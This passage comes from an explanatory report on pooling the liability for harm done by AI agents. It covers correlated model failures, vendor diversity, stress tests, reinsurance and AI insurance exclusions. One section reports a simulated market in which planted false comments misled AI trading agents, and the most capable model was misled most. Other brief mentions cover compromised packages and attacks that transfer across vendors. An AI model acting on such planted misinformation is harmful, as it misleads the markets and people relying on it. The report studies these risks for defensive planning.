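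The variance of this remaining behavior was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging many models could not reduce it below 0.010. This correlation floor implies an average correlation of about 0.48 (0.010/0.021). By the earlier formula, even unlimited such models would diversify only as well as about two independent ones (1/0.48 ≈ 2.1).

That number is not yet reliable enough to use in a pool's calculation. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior that remains after removing the price gap isn't necessarily wrong. Two models that both sell when analysts turn pessimistic may both have a good reason. A weak model may also match the others poorly just because it responds erratically, which would make correlation appear to rise with capability. Most of the models tested were also small and cheap.

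The finding about vendors is weaker than it looks. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four vendors, so any seven of them include only three pairs that share a vendor. With so few, the comparison could easily miss a real effect of sharing a vendor. The 21 pairs also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

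Ross and colleagues then simulated whole markets to see when similar behavior does harm. Each market had one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were AI agents from one model family. As AI agents replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value, because the agents agreed with one another and were right.

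In the harmful version, every agent received eight comments per round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The average pricing error in markets with only AI traders reached five to seven times that in markets with only random traders. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

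The same comments misled all three model families, so a market that mixed them would probably have gone wrong too. But Ross and colleagues did not test a mixed market, and they repeated each condition only three times. They also note that real markets have many assets and traders who adapt.

### What mixing can remove

The paper's most useful tool for a pool is a formula that splits the remaining behavior into three independent parts. Agents from one model family share the first part, all agents share the second, and the third is unique to each agent. If their variances are F, A and U, then:

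correlation within a family = (F + A) / (F + A + U)

correlation between families = A / (F + A + U)

Suppose F is 30% of the total, A is 20% and U is 50%. Then two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. In a very large pool with one family, the variance per member can't fall below 50% of a single agent's variance. With four equal families the floor is 20% + 30%/4 = 27.5%, and with any number of families it stays above 20%.

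In the simulated markets, A came mostly from the agents' circumstances. They all started with the same cash and holdings, so they reached their limits at about the same time whatever model they ran. Pool members that all used the same instruction template or spending limit could also be alike, and changing vendors would not help.

The formula assumes that what models in one family share is unrelated to what models in another family share. Evidence that capable models from different companies behave alike casts doubt on this assumption. A manager using the formula should count any similarity between companies' models as part of A, even if it comes from their training rather than their surroundings.

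### Shared suppliers and shared mistakes

In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report that distinguishes two ways AI losses can spread. As Cueto explains in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026), *concentration* means that many companies rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure. *Correlation* means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because their data, assumptions or decision logic are similar, even if they share no supplier.

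A dependency register reveals concentration but can easily miss correlation. Two banks might buy agents from different vendors and find that both approve the same kind of fraudulent loan. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that in such cases the systems keep running, so there is no outage to draw attention. According to Zurich, the pattern might emerge only through complaints, claims or lawsuits at separate companies. A pool's manager sees claims from many companies and is well placed to notice the pattern, but only if the claims records describe the mistake as well as the vendor.

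The Zurich report draws on 50 interviews, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. It is reasonable evidence that an insurer takes cross-vendor failures seriously, and the distinction is useful. But the report doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, so a manager can't use it to decide whether the common cause in the example should be 0.05 points or 0.2.

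### Why backup providers help less than they seem to

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a more optimistic view of failures at a single provider. Each provider runs several model families, which can fail in different ways. Most application developers also keep a hot backup, a second provider ready to take over immediately.

A backup provider works well when the main one goes down. The agent's request times out or returns an error, and its software sends the request to the backup instead. Customers could be working again within a minute.

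If the vendor instead releases an update that makes agents pay invoices twice, every request succeeds, so no error triggers the switch to the backup. Even if the backup works, the duplicate payments continue until a person or a monitoring program notices them.

Suppose that in the original one-vendor pool, the 0.5% yearly chance of a shock was made up of a 0.3% chance of an outage and a 0.2% chance of wrong actions that nobody noticed at first. Even if backups dealt with every outage, there would still be a 0.2% yearly chance of 600 failures, and the 99.9% level would still be about $60m. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that such switching arrangements mainly help individual organizations manage load and weren't designed to contain harmful behavior across many agents.

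Once someone has detected the wrong actions, backups become useful. A member with a tested backup can switch off the faulty model and keep working, while a member without one has to either close part of the business or hope that its own agent is unaffected, and some will leave a faulty agent running too long. The pool could therefore reward members for having both quick detection and a working backup, since together they reduce the share of agents that fail in a shock.

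Switching also creates new shared exposure. If all 250 customers of one vendor move to the same backup during an outage, a fault at that second vendor would reach 500 agents until they move back. The sudden load could itself cause the fault. The software that does the switching may also be a common dependency. For example, if an operator had installed LiteLLM to avoid relying on one vendor, the attackers who compromised it in 2026 could have looked there for the access keys to every vendor the operator used.

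### What engineers learned from writing programs several times

Software engineers have tried for decades to get reliability from diversity. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. With three versions, the system still works if one makes a mistake. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that it was mostly confined to safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Interest has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap.

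The idea depends on separate teams making errors independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), and Ron and colleagues later repeated the experiment with coding agents. As the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts, each of the 27 versions of the program went through a million automated tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors was false for this program.

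A theory published a year before the experiment explains how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. In Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985), some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If two versions are written independently, the chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ²:

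P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which independent versions would fail together. The variance can't be negative, so unless every input is equally hard, the versions fail together more often than that. The confusing invoices discussed earlier are an example, because all the errors fell on the same ten invoices.

This looks like bad news for mixing vendors, but it assumes that all versions find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) drops that assumption. If teams use two deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty, the formula becomes:

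P(both fail) = (average θ_A × average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* reaches the same conclusion for systems with redundant hardware.

Agents that struggle with different invoices are less likely to fail together, but a fairly small overlap is enough to cancel this advantage. Suppose agents A and B each struggle with ten invoices out of 100 and have a 50% chance of error on each of those. If they struggle with entirely different invoices, they never both fail on the same one. If one invoice is hard for both, the joint failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%, the same as for independent errors. If two are hard for both, the rate is 0.5%, and with all ten it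 is 2.5%.

Two language models trained on much the same text, with similar goals, are more like separate teams using the same method than teams using different methods. It might be better to pair a model that reads invoices with an ordinary program that compares each payment with the purchase order. An odd layout can't affect the program, although the program is useless when there is no purchase order. Mixing vendors across a pool's members makes shared failures smaller but more frequent, while a good check inside each agent prevents some of them.

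Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies how tests make each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If a pool runs every agent through the same test suite, members will fix the same faults and may be left with the same undetected faults. The tests are still worth running because they remove failures, but a manager who measured the agents' diversity before they passed the suite should measure it again afterward with new tests.

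### Training several models on the same data

Operators could also try to create diversity by training several models themselves. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a single dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case, and the answer depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers that a model starts from. Training again with new random numbers then gives a fresh chance of getting the case right. Let q be the chance that one model errs on a particular case, and suppose q is below one half. Let u measure how unstable the training method is: the chance that it gives a different answer on that case when it keeps the same random numbers but gets new data from the same source. Cohen and colleagues prove that for most training sets, the chance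 that k separately trained models all fail is at most:

(2q + √u)^k

With q = 5%, u = 1% and three models, the bound is (0.1 + 0.1)³ = 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of training sets. If each model had its own independent data, the chance that all three fail would be 0.05³, or about 0.01%, so reusing the data still weakens the guarantee.

Other errors arise because the training data lack the relevant cases, and retraining on the same data doesn't fix them. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is of an unusual type, and the training data contain 1,000 invoices. The chance that the data include none of that type is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If they include none, every model may get such invoices wrong, however many models the operator trains. Reducing that 37% to 0.1% would take about 6,900 invoices. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for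 more data.

An alternative is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. Each model is then somewhat weaker because it has less training data, but the models are less likely to fail together. According to the theory, two models trained this way have a lower worst-case rate of joint failure than two copies of one model trained on all the data. This result assumes that the training method can learn the correct rule. If it can't, the models may make the same error however the data are divided.

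The proofs cover programs that sort cases into two classes, which is far from what an agent does. They also treat training data as the main thing the models share. Operators usually adapt a foundation model someone else trained, and Cohen and colleagues note that sharing this starting point can cause further joint errors. Even if four members adapt copies of one foundation model with their own records, the manager should put them in the same vendor block.

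### Ethereum's several clients

Ethereum has tried vendor diversity at full scale. Its validators run programs called clients, and several teams write competing clients from one public specification. The community encourages validators to spread across clients, because Ethereum needs votes from two-thirds of the stake to make new blocks permanent.

The outage of December 2025 tested this. A bug in one client, Prysm, disrupted the validators that used it, but less than a third of the stake went offline. Validators on other clients kept voting, and Ethereum continued to make blocks permanent. It would have stopped doing so if more than a third of the stake had been on Prysm and gone offline. The outage was close to the favorable case in the vendor example, in which one group fails and the others carry on.

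An earlier incident was less favorable. In May 2023, Ethereum twice briefly stopped making blocks permanent after the same unusual votes overloaded two clients, Prysm and Teku. Separate teams had written them, but both handled a rare input badly, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. Other clients handled the votes, and the network recovered.

These incidents support separating members by vendor, but faults are harder to detect in agents. Clients have to produce identical results from an exact specification, so any disagreement between them immediately reveals a fault. Comparing how two agents handle a customer complaint doesn't reliably reveal faults, because different responses can be right and both agents can make the same mistake.

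### What diversity costs

Some members would have to use a model they consider second best. In the favorable vendor example, mixing reduces collateral by about $44m. If locking up money costs 5% a year, that saves the pool about $2.2m annually, enough to cover 22 extra failures. The failure rate of the 750 members who changed vendors could therefore rise from 1% to nearly 4% before the extra claims used up the saving. But if 0.2 points of the shock are common to all vendors, mixing reduces collateral by only about $1.3m and saves about $65,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one extra failure.

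A wider mix also gives attackers more components to try. An attacker who wants to harm any member of the pool can look for the weakest of four vendors. But compromising one vendor affects fewer members, which may discourage attackers who prefer widely shared targets. The tradeoff is worse inside a single agent that can act on the instructions of either of two models, because an attacker needs to compromise only one. If both models have to approve an action, the attacker needs to fool both, but the agent will also be slower and block more legitimate work.

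Even when the pool would gain from diversity, individual members have little reason to provide it. Suppose all 1,000 members use the best model, and changing to another would cost a member $500 a year in extra mistakes. If one member switches to a model that fails independently, the pool needs about $61,000 less collateral, which saves about $3,000 a year. With equal charges, all members share that saving, so a member would gain only about $3 a year from a switch that costs it $500, and wouldn't make it. Ross and colleagues describe the same problem for AI users in general and suggest that solving it may require coordination. A pool can coordinate its members by charging each for its part in the worst years, as described earlier, so that a member that switches keeps almost all of the $3,000. This reward is justified only if the new model does fail independently.

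### When to grant a diversification discount

A single discount for "using a different model" would reward members for protection they may not have. The manager should decide separately for each type of failure:

| Type of failure | What the member has to show | What the discount should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | A drill in which the agent switches to another provider and finishes its task | Claims for downtime, if the pool pays them |
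| Faulty update at one vendor | Invoices and request logs that confirm a different foundation model, not just a different brand | Shocks at the other vendors |
| Compromised package | A scan showing that the agent doesn't contain the package | That package only; a different model earns nothing |
| False information in a data feed | A feed with a different origin | That feed only; a different model earns nothing |
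| Court ruling | A different jurisdiction or kind of work | Rulings that wouldn't apply there |
| Mistake or attack that crosses vendors | Few joint failures in a transfer test | Only as much as the test supports |

The last row determines most of the collateral, and no pool can establish it from its own history. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence between programs when the required failure rates are extremely low. Under the 3/T rule, showing that a cross-vendor shock has a yearly probability below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a shock.

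A transfer test has the easier task of measuring how often something that makes many of one vendor's agents fail also makes the other vendors' agents fail. The manager looks for inputs, attacks or false documents that cause widespread failures among one vendor's agents, without first checking the other vendors' agents, and then tries each one on those agents. The manager repeats this starting from each vendor in turn.

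If none of n independent scenarios spreads to another vendor, the 95% upper bound on the share that would is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In the four-vendor example, that share of each vendor's 0.5% shock becomes the common cause:

| Scenarios tried, none of which spread | Upper bound on the share that crosses vendors | Expected shortfall at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20% | $60m |
| 29 | 10% | $40m |
| 59 | 5% | $30m |
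| 149 | 2% | $23m |

With one vendor, the pool would need $62m by this measure. Fourteen clean scenarios therefore justify almost no discount, while 59 justify cutting the collateral by about half. If a failure had spread in one of the 59, the upper bound would be about 8% and the pool would need about $36m.

The scenarios have to differ substantially, because fifty rewordings of one malicious email are closer to one scenario than to fifty. The scenarios also have to resemble the shocks that threaten the pool, and an attacker will look for ones that the manager didn't try. The calculation still relies on the assumed 0.5% chance of a shock at each vendor, so the manager should repeat it with higher values. When a vendor replaces its model, the manager should suspend the discount until testing the new one.

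## Stress-testing the pool and placing losses it cannot carry

A pool can hold too little money for its largest shared failure even if it keeps a good register, charges members fairly and spreads them over several vendors. A stress test identifies that failure in advance. Members must then put up more collateral, find someone else to cover the loss, or accept that victims will bear it.

### Removing one dependency at a time

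The manager takes each important component in the dependency register and does the following:

1. Assume that the component fails for everyone who uses it. Test an outage separately from a fault that leaves agents running but acting wrongly, because the two lead to different claims.
2. Count the members hit, including any that would switch to the component as a backup.
3. Multiply by the share likely to cause a covered loss and by the payout per claim.
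4. Subtract whatever the pool's own assets would lose in the same event, and leave out anything the pool couldn't sell in time.
5. Find the number of failures at which claims would use up the remaining assets.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 agents caps payouts at $100,000 each and has $20m left after setting aside money for ordinary claims. It keeps $4m of that in shares of the company that makes Model A, and the manager expects those shares to halve in price if the model fails.

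| Component that fails | Members that use it | Likely failures | Claims | Assets left | Result | Failures that would empty the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 | 270 | $27m | $18m | $9m short | 180 (40% of users) |
| Model B | 250 | 150 | $15m | $20m | $5m left | 200 (80%) |
| Shared package | 700 | 140 | $14m | $20m | $6m left | 200 (29%) |
| Cloud X (outage) | 400 | 20 | $2m | $20m | $18m left | 200 (50%) |
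| Exchange-rate feed | 150 | 120 | $12m | $20m | $8m left | Not possible |

On these estimates, only Model A would empty the pool. It would also take the fewest failures to do so, because the shares would fall in value at the same time. Selling the shares beforehand would raise the number of failures required from 180 to 200, but the pool would still be $7m short.

The last column doesn't depend on how many agents the manager expects to fail, so it remains useful when that estimate is poor. The shared package leaves the pool with $6m to spare if 20% of its users fail, but the pool would run out if 29% did. Few managers could tell those two rates apart in advance. Bank regulators call this search for the smallest ruinous event a reverse stress test.

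The manager should then repeat the test for pairs of components that a single cause could affect, such as two models vulnerable to the same attack. Members that use both should be counted only once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers' scenarios also define the event precisely, trace how losses would spread, and estimate the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. It also describes chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Running these tests on a safe copy of members' systems could replace some of the guesses in the "likely failures" column.

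### Surviving the two largest defaults

Clearing houses, which pay when one side of a trade defaults, follow a simpler standard. International rules require the most important ones to hold enough to survive the default of the two members that would cost them most in "extreme but plausible" conditions. *Dear Prudence, won't you come out to play* (Murphy and Nahai-Williamson, 2014) explains the calculation. The clearing house imagines several market crises, works out what each member would lose in each one, and subtracts the collateral that member has posted. It then adds the two largest remaining losses in each crisis and holds enough to cover the largest total. In the paper's example, the totals for three crises are $640 million, $270 million and $1.11 billion, so the clearing house needs $1.11 billion.

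The standard does not adjust for the number of members. It works tolerably well when a few members hold most of the risk, as they usually do at clearing houses. Murphy and Nahai-Williamson simulated a clearing house with 30 members and a deliberately high default rate of 5%. When risk was concentrated roughly as they had observed at a real clearing house, a fund built to the standard covered 69% of the loss exceeded in only 1% of cases. When all 30 members posed equal risk, it covered only 18%, and coverage fell further as the number of members grew.

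An agent pool with equal payout caps is an extreme version of the equal case. In the running example, the two largest members could cost the pool $200,000 between them. That amount would run out in about 97% of ordinary years, and a shock year would bring 300 times as much in claims. (A clearing house's shared fund has an easier task, because each defaulter's own collateral pays first.)

Capponi, Wang and Zhang (2018) find that a shared fund built to cover two defaults leads members to take too much risk because others will bear part of the loss. *Assessing the Safety of Central Counterparties* (2021) proposes a measure of safety that doesn't assume any particular number of defaults.

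A better standard for an agent pool would be based on shared components instead of members. The pool should survive the failure of its largest shared component, or of the two largest if one cause could plausibly hit both. In the table, if Models A and B both failed, the pool would face $42m in claims with $18m of assets.

### When to run the test again

Clearing houses repeat their stress tests daily because members' positions change. An agent pool can update the arithmetic just as often if it collects its register automatically. Estimating how many agents would fail takes more work, so the manager needs to decide in advance what will prompt a new estimate.

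The stress test provides one trigger for action. Each user of Model B adds $60,000 to the likely claims, so the pool could cover a failure of Model B with 333 users but not with 334. If the manager sets an alert at 300 users, members still have time to add collateral or choose another model. The same alert would catch a provider's customers all moving to the same replacement after it retires a model.

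The manager should also retest when a widely used model gains new abilities, even if nobody has found a defect in it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws changed the risks for everyone. Other reasons to retest are a newly discovered weakness in a shared component, a court ruling that raises payouts, a large claim, and a change in what the pool owns.

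### Splitting the running example

In the running example, members need $61.3m because the pool covers both individual failures and the common shock. The pool could cover only individual failures and pass on losses from the common shock.

Without the shock, each agent has about a 0.70% chance of failing in a year, so the pool averages seven failures a year. The chance of more than 16 is just under 0.1%, so the pool needs $1.6m to cover losses at the 99.9% level.

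| | Individual failures | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Claims in a bad year | $1.6m | About $60m |
| Collateral per member if the pool keeps the loss | $1,600 | About $60,000 |

The pool keeps 70% of the average claims with less than 3% of the collateral, and adding members again reduces the collateral each one needs.

The contract has to specify where the pool's responsibility ends. The simpler way is an annual limit, where the pool pays the first $2m of losses each year and another party pays the rest, whatever the cause. The contract could instead divide losses by cause, with the pool paying for isolated mistakes and the other party paying for faults in a shared component, but every claim could then lead to an argument about what went wrong. Ordinary failures would almost never total more than $2m in a year, so the annual limit would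 work nearly as well as a division by cause.

It would work less well for medium-sized shocks. If a faulty data feed hit 15 agents, for example, the pool would pay most or all of the $1.5m itself. The manager should include such events when choosing the limit.

### Event limits, exclusions and proportional payouts

If nobody takes the common shock, the pool can limit its promise. An exclusion means that it pays nothing for a shared failure. An event limit caps the total it pays for any one event. With proportional payouts, every claimant gets the same share of whatever is available. Here is what each would mean for 600 victims who have each lost $100,000:

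| Rule | Paid by the pool | What victims receive | Left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | $0 | Nothing | $60m |
| $10m event limit, first come, first served | $10m | 100 are paid in full and 500 get nothing | $50m |
| $10m event limit, proportional payouts | $10m | About $16,700 each | $50m |

Victims can still sue the operators, but the pool exists partly because operators may not have the money.

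An exclusion also has the odd effect of making a victim's payout depend on how many other people the same fault harmed. Someone harmed by an agent's isolated mistake gets $100,000, while someone with the same loss gets nothing if the fault hit hundreds of others. Victims can't know whether they will be paid until someone has investigated.

Proportional payouts treat victims equally but take longer, because the pool can't calculate the final share until it knows the total claims, some of which could arrive months later. The pool could pay a small share at once and the rest after a deadline. US nuclear insurance has a related safeguard. Payouts can't exceed 15% of the funds until a federal court approves a plan for setting priorities.

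Exclusions and event limits need a definition of an event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Insurers often decide such questions by time and place, which are poor guides to software failures. The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026 were seven months apart and had different immediate causes, so they were probably two events, but a login stolen in the first might cause a loss after the second. The same report suggests stating in the contract what links losses into one event, such as whether similar errors traceable to one bad dataset count as a single loss. That wouldn't settle how to count the cross-vendor failures that Zurich and the University of St. Gallen describe, in which separate models make similar mistakes without a common supplier.

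Vague policy wording can lead to long, expensive disputes. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, with about $1.4 billion at stake. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. Small businesses harmed by an AI agent couldn't wait that long for a dispute to be resolved.

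### Who could carry the common event

Fully funded bonds would pay every victim even if all 1,000 agents failed, but locking up $100m would cost about $5m a year at a 5% cost of capital. They may still make sense for the few agents that can do the most damage, with the pool covering the others up to a lower cap.

**Reinsurance.** A reinsurer can carry the shock more cheaply than the members if it can use the same capital to back unrelated risks. Suppose it covers five unrelated disasters, each of which would cost $60m and has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year. The chance that at least two happen in the same year is about 0.025%, so $60m is enough to cover all five at the 99.9% level, or $12m each.

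The saving disappears if the other four "disasters" are agent pools that use the same model. It also shrinks if the reinsurer backs ordinary business policies that would have to pay for losses from the same AI fault. A reinsurer therefore needs its own register of shared dependencies. It could pass some of the loss to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. However, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that nobody has agreed on an AI-disaster trigger that would closely match insured losses.

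Model providers are usually best placed to prevent faults in their models, which makes them an attractive choice to bear these losses. But they generally limit what they owe a business customer to 12 months of fees. If each of the 600 failed operators had paid $10,000 in fees over that period, they could recover at most $6m of the $60m. The main exception CSIS identifies is for intellectual-property claims, against which several providers protect their customers.

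Even without the limit, a provider might not have enough insurance, since its model's failure would affect far more than one pool. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Five shocks like the one in the running example would exhaust that cover. Legislators could make providers liable for certain catastrophic harms without proof of fault. That would give providers a stronger incentive to prevent defects, but it wouldn't guarantee that they could pay.

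**A mutual of frontier developers.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that the leading AI companies insure one another against catastrophic losses. If one company's model failed, the others would help pay, so each would have a reason to check its rivals' safety practices. The arrangement suits a fault at one company much better than an attack that works on every model, because such an attack would leave all the members needing money at once. The proposal is meant for losses far above $60m, so a small pool might never qualify for help.

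A government can borrow after a disaster and recover the money over many years, so it can carry a loss that would bankrupt a private fund. Whether it should depends partly on how the other parties that could bear the loss would respond.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that private arrangements will come first, starting with providers' contractual promises and businesses' use of several vendors. Mutual pools would come next, followed by pooled reinsurance, catastrophe bonds and finally government. This order is based on a judgment about what is politically and commercially feasible. The early arrangements would also do the least for victims of a very large shared failure.

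### Calling on members after a loss

A pool can require members to pay more after a large loss instead of collecting all the money in advance. Two industries have long relied on this approach.

Shipowners insure their liabilities through mutual clubs, the first of which dates from 1855. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) explains that 12 clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's large commercial ships. When a claim exceeds $10 million, the clubs share the excess. They also buy reinsurance together, which for 2025–26 covers a single claim up to $3.1 billion. Beyond that, the clubs have agreed to share losses up to a limit of roughly $9 billion.

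US nuclear plants have a similar arrangement under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to the end of 2065. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US nuclear regulator, gives the figures as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500m |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158m per reactor | About $15 billion |
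| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750m |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more relief | No fixed amount |

The owners don't have to deposit the second layer in advance. Under the statute text that OpenJurist reproduces, calls can begin when losses appear likely to exceed the first layer, so victims needn't wait for that layer to run out. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, well within the $140m of private cover then available, so the accident didn't test the second layer.

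Both schemes depend on most members being able to pay when one of them suffers a disaster. After an accident at one nuclear plant, the owners of the others can help pay. But in an agent pool, the members asked for money may be the ones whose agents have just failed.

Suppose the pool in the running example still covers losses from the common shock and holds only $1.6m. In an unusually bad year without a shock, 22 agents fail and the pool is $600,000 short, which it can cover by calling $600 from each member. In a shock year, 600 agents fail and the pool is $58.4m short, so the call rises to $58,400 each. If the 600 operators whose agents failed can't pay, the other 400 owe $146,000 each, which is more than the full bond they joined the pool to avoid posting.

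Calls work much better in the favorable four-vendor pool, where a shock at one vendor causes about 155 failures. The roughly 750 members that use other vendors could cover the shortfall by paying about $18,500 each. So a pool can rely on calls to the extent that its members don't share the failed component.

The stress test should count only the calls that members are likely to pay. If the pool in the first table could call up to $20,000 from each member, it might claim to have another $20m. But when Model A fails, only the 550 members that don't use it are likely to pay, which would bring in $11m. That would still cover the $9m shortfall if the money arrived in time. When the shared package fails, the manager should count on only $6m.

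Even healthy members might not pay. A nuclear plant's owner has a license and a valuable site to protect, while a small company that runs one agent can close or leave the pool. The pool could ask a bank to guarantee each member's call, but the bank would charge for the guarantee and might demand its own collateral.

Afroze proposes mutual pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources, with membership compulsory above a certain scale. Each pool would pay the first $50m of a claim, the pools would share the part between $50m and $500m, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Compulsory membership would stop safer companies from staying out. But banks, hospitals and recruiters may all use the same model, so its failure could bring large claims to all three pools at once, when each would need help from the others. Afroze compares the CrowdStrike outage with a collision at sea, since both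 can cause rare and very large losses. But a collision doesn't usually damage the rest of the fleet, which makes its losses easier to share.

### What insurers do now

Most insurance for harm caused by agents is unintentional. It comes from businesses' older policies for professional mistakes, cyberattacks or injuries, which neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Rosanes notes that the company behind the estimate sells AI insurance and would benefit if businesses bought more of it.

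Many insurers are now securing the right to remove that coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08). Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* describes a new exclusion for general liability policies that removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests. In July, ISO's parent company confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for agents.

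An insurer with permission to use an exclusion won't necessarily use it. AIG said it had no current plans to apply the one it had filed. But some insurers have gone further than ISO. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because a claimant mentioned AI in a lawsuit, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* maps the market as it stood in May 2026. Three people compared 55 threats, such as deepfake fraud and invented answers, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. That produced 1,430 combinations, but insurers had taken a public position on only 461:

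| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered explicitly | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The study included specialist AI products and counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material said so, without checking the contracts. It describes its figure as an upper limit, and the figure doesn't mean that insurers cover half of all AI risk. By contrast, a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of business insurance. CSIS counted 90 of the table's 112 combinations as excluded.

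The study found no product that covers an insurer's accumulated losses when one foundation model fails across many customers. It argues that such an event breaks several conditions for private insurance at once. The losses aren't independent, they have no clear maximum, and customers wouldn't pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. But some individual policies don't mention such failures, so an insurer might have to pay thousands of separate claims after a model failure without having agreed to cover the failure as a whole.

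*Underwriting the Agent Economy* advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at upstream model providers, including outages, systemic defects and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This exclusion resembles the split in the running example, but it could remove much more than the common shock from coverage. Suppose one company's agent invents a refund policy. The insurer could blame the model, while the company could say its own instructions were unclear and the insurer should pay. The report concedes that it is often impossible to tell such causes apart without good technical logs. An insurer that wants to exclude only shared failures could instead keep paying for isolated errors and exclude losses above a set total from the same model version.

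Other insurers are clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. Fenwick notes that some cyber insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover deepfake fraud and AI-driven attacks. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, argued in October against broad exclusions, citing "very limited claim activity to date". Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. The small number of claims so far is also weak evidence about a shock that may happen once in 200 years, and the chief executive acknowledged that insurers still need to understand how the risks add up.

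Broad exclusions leave businesses without cover for isolated mistakes, which creates demand for cover that a pool can provide well. They don't help the pool's manager with the common shock. Specialist AI policies now offer at most about $50m per customer, less than the $60m in the running example, and an insurer that offered $60m could still exclude failures at model providers.

### The case for a public backstop

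CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that Congress should prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses but introduce it in stages. Operators and their insurers would pay first, the AI industry would pay next through calls on its members, and the government would pay only when both layers ran out. CSIS cites a rough outline that puts roughly $500m in the first layer and tens of billions in the second.

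The argument rests on earlier cases in which private insurers wouldn't carry a correlated risk alone. The US government backed nuclear insurance in 1957, Britain helped create a terrorism pool in 1993 after bombings in London, and the United States set up its own terrorism program after the September 11 attacks in 2001. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that if insurers all withdrew after an AI disaster, the wider economic damage could far exceed the original losses. A plan agreed in advance might keep them from withdrawing.

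The nuclear scheme would need major changes. As CSIS points out, reactors are in known locations and one agency regulates them all. A faulty model, by contrast, could cause losses in thousands of unrelated businesses. Congress would have to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and who decides. CSIS also wants a national database of AI incidents first, because the government would otherwise have little basis for setting the layers or the price.

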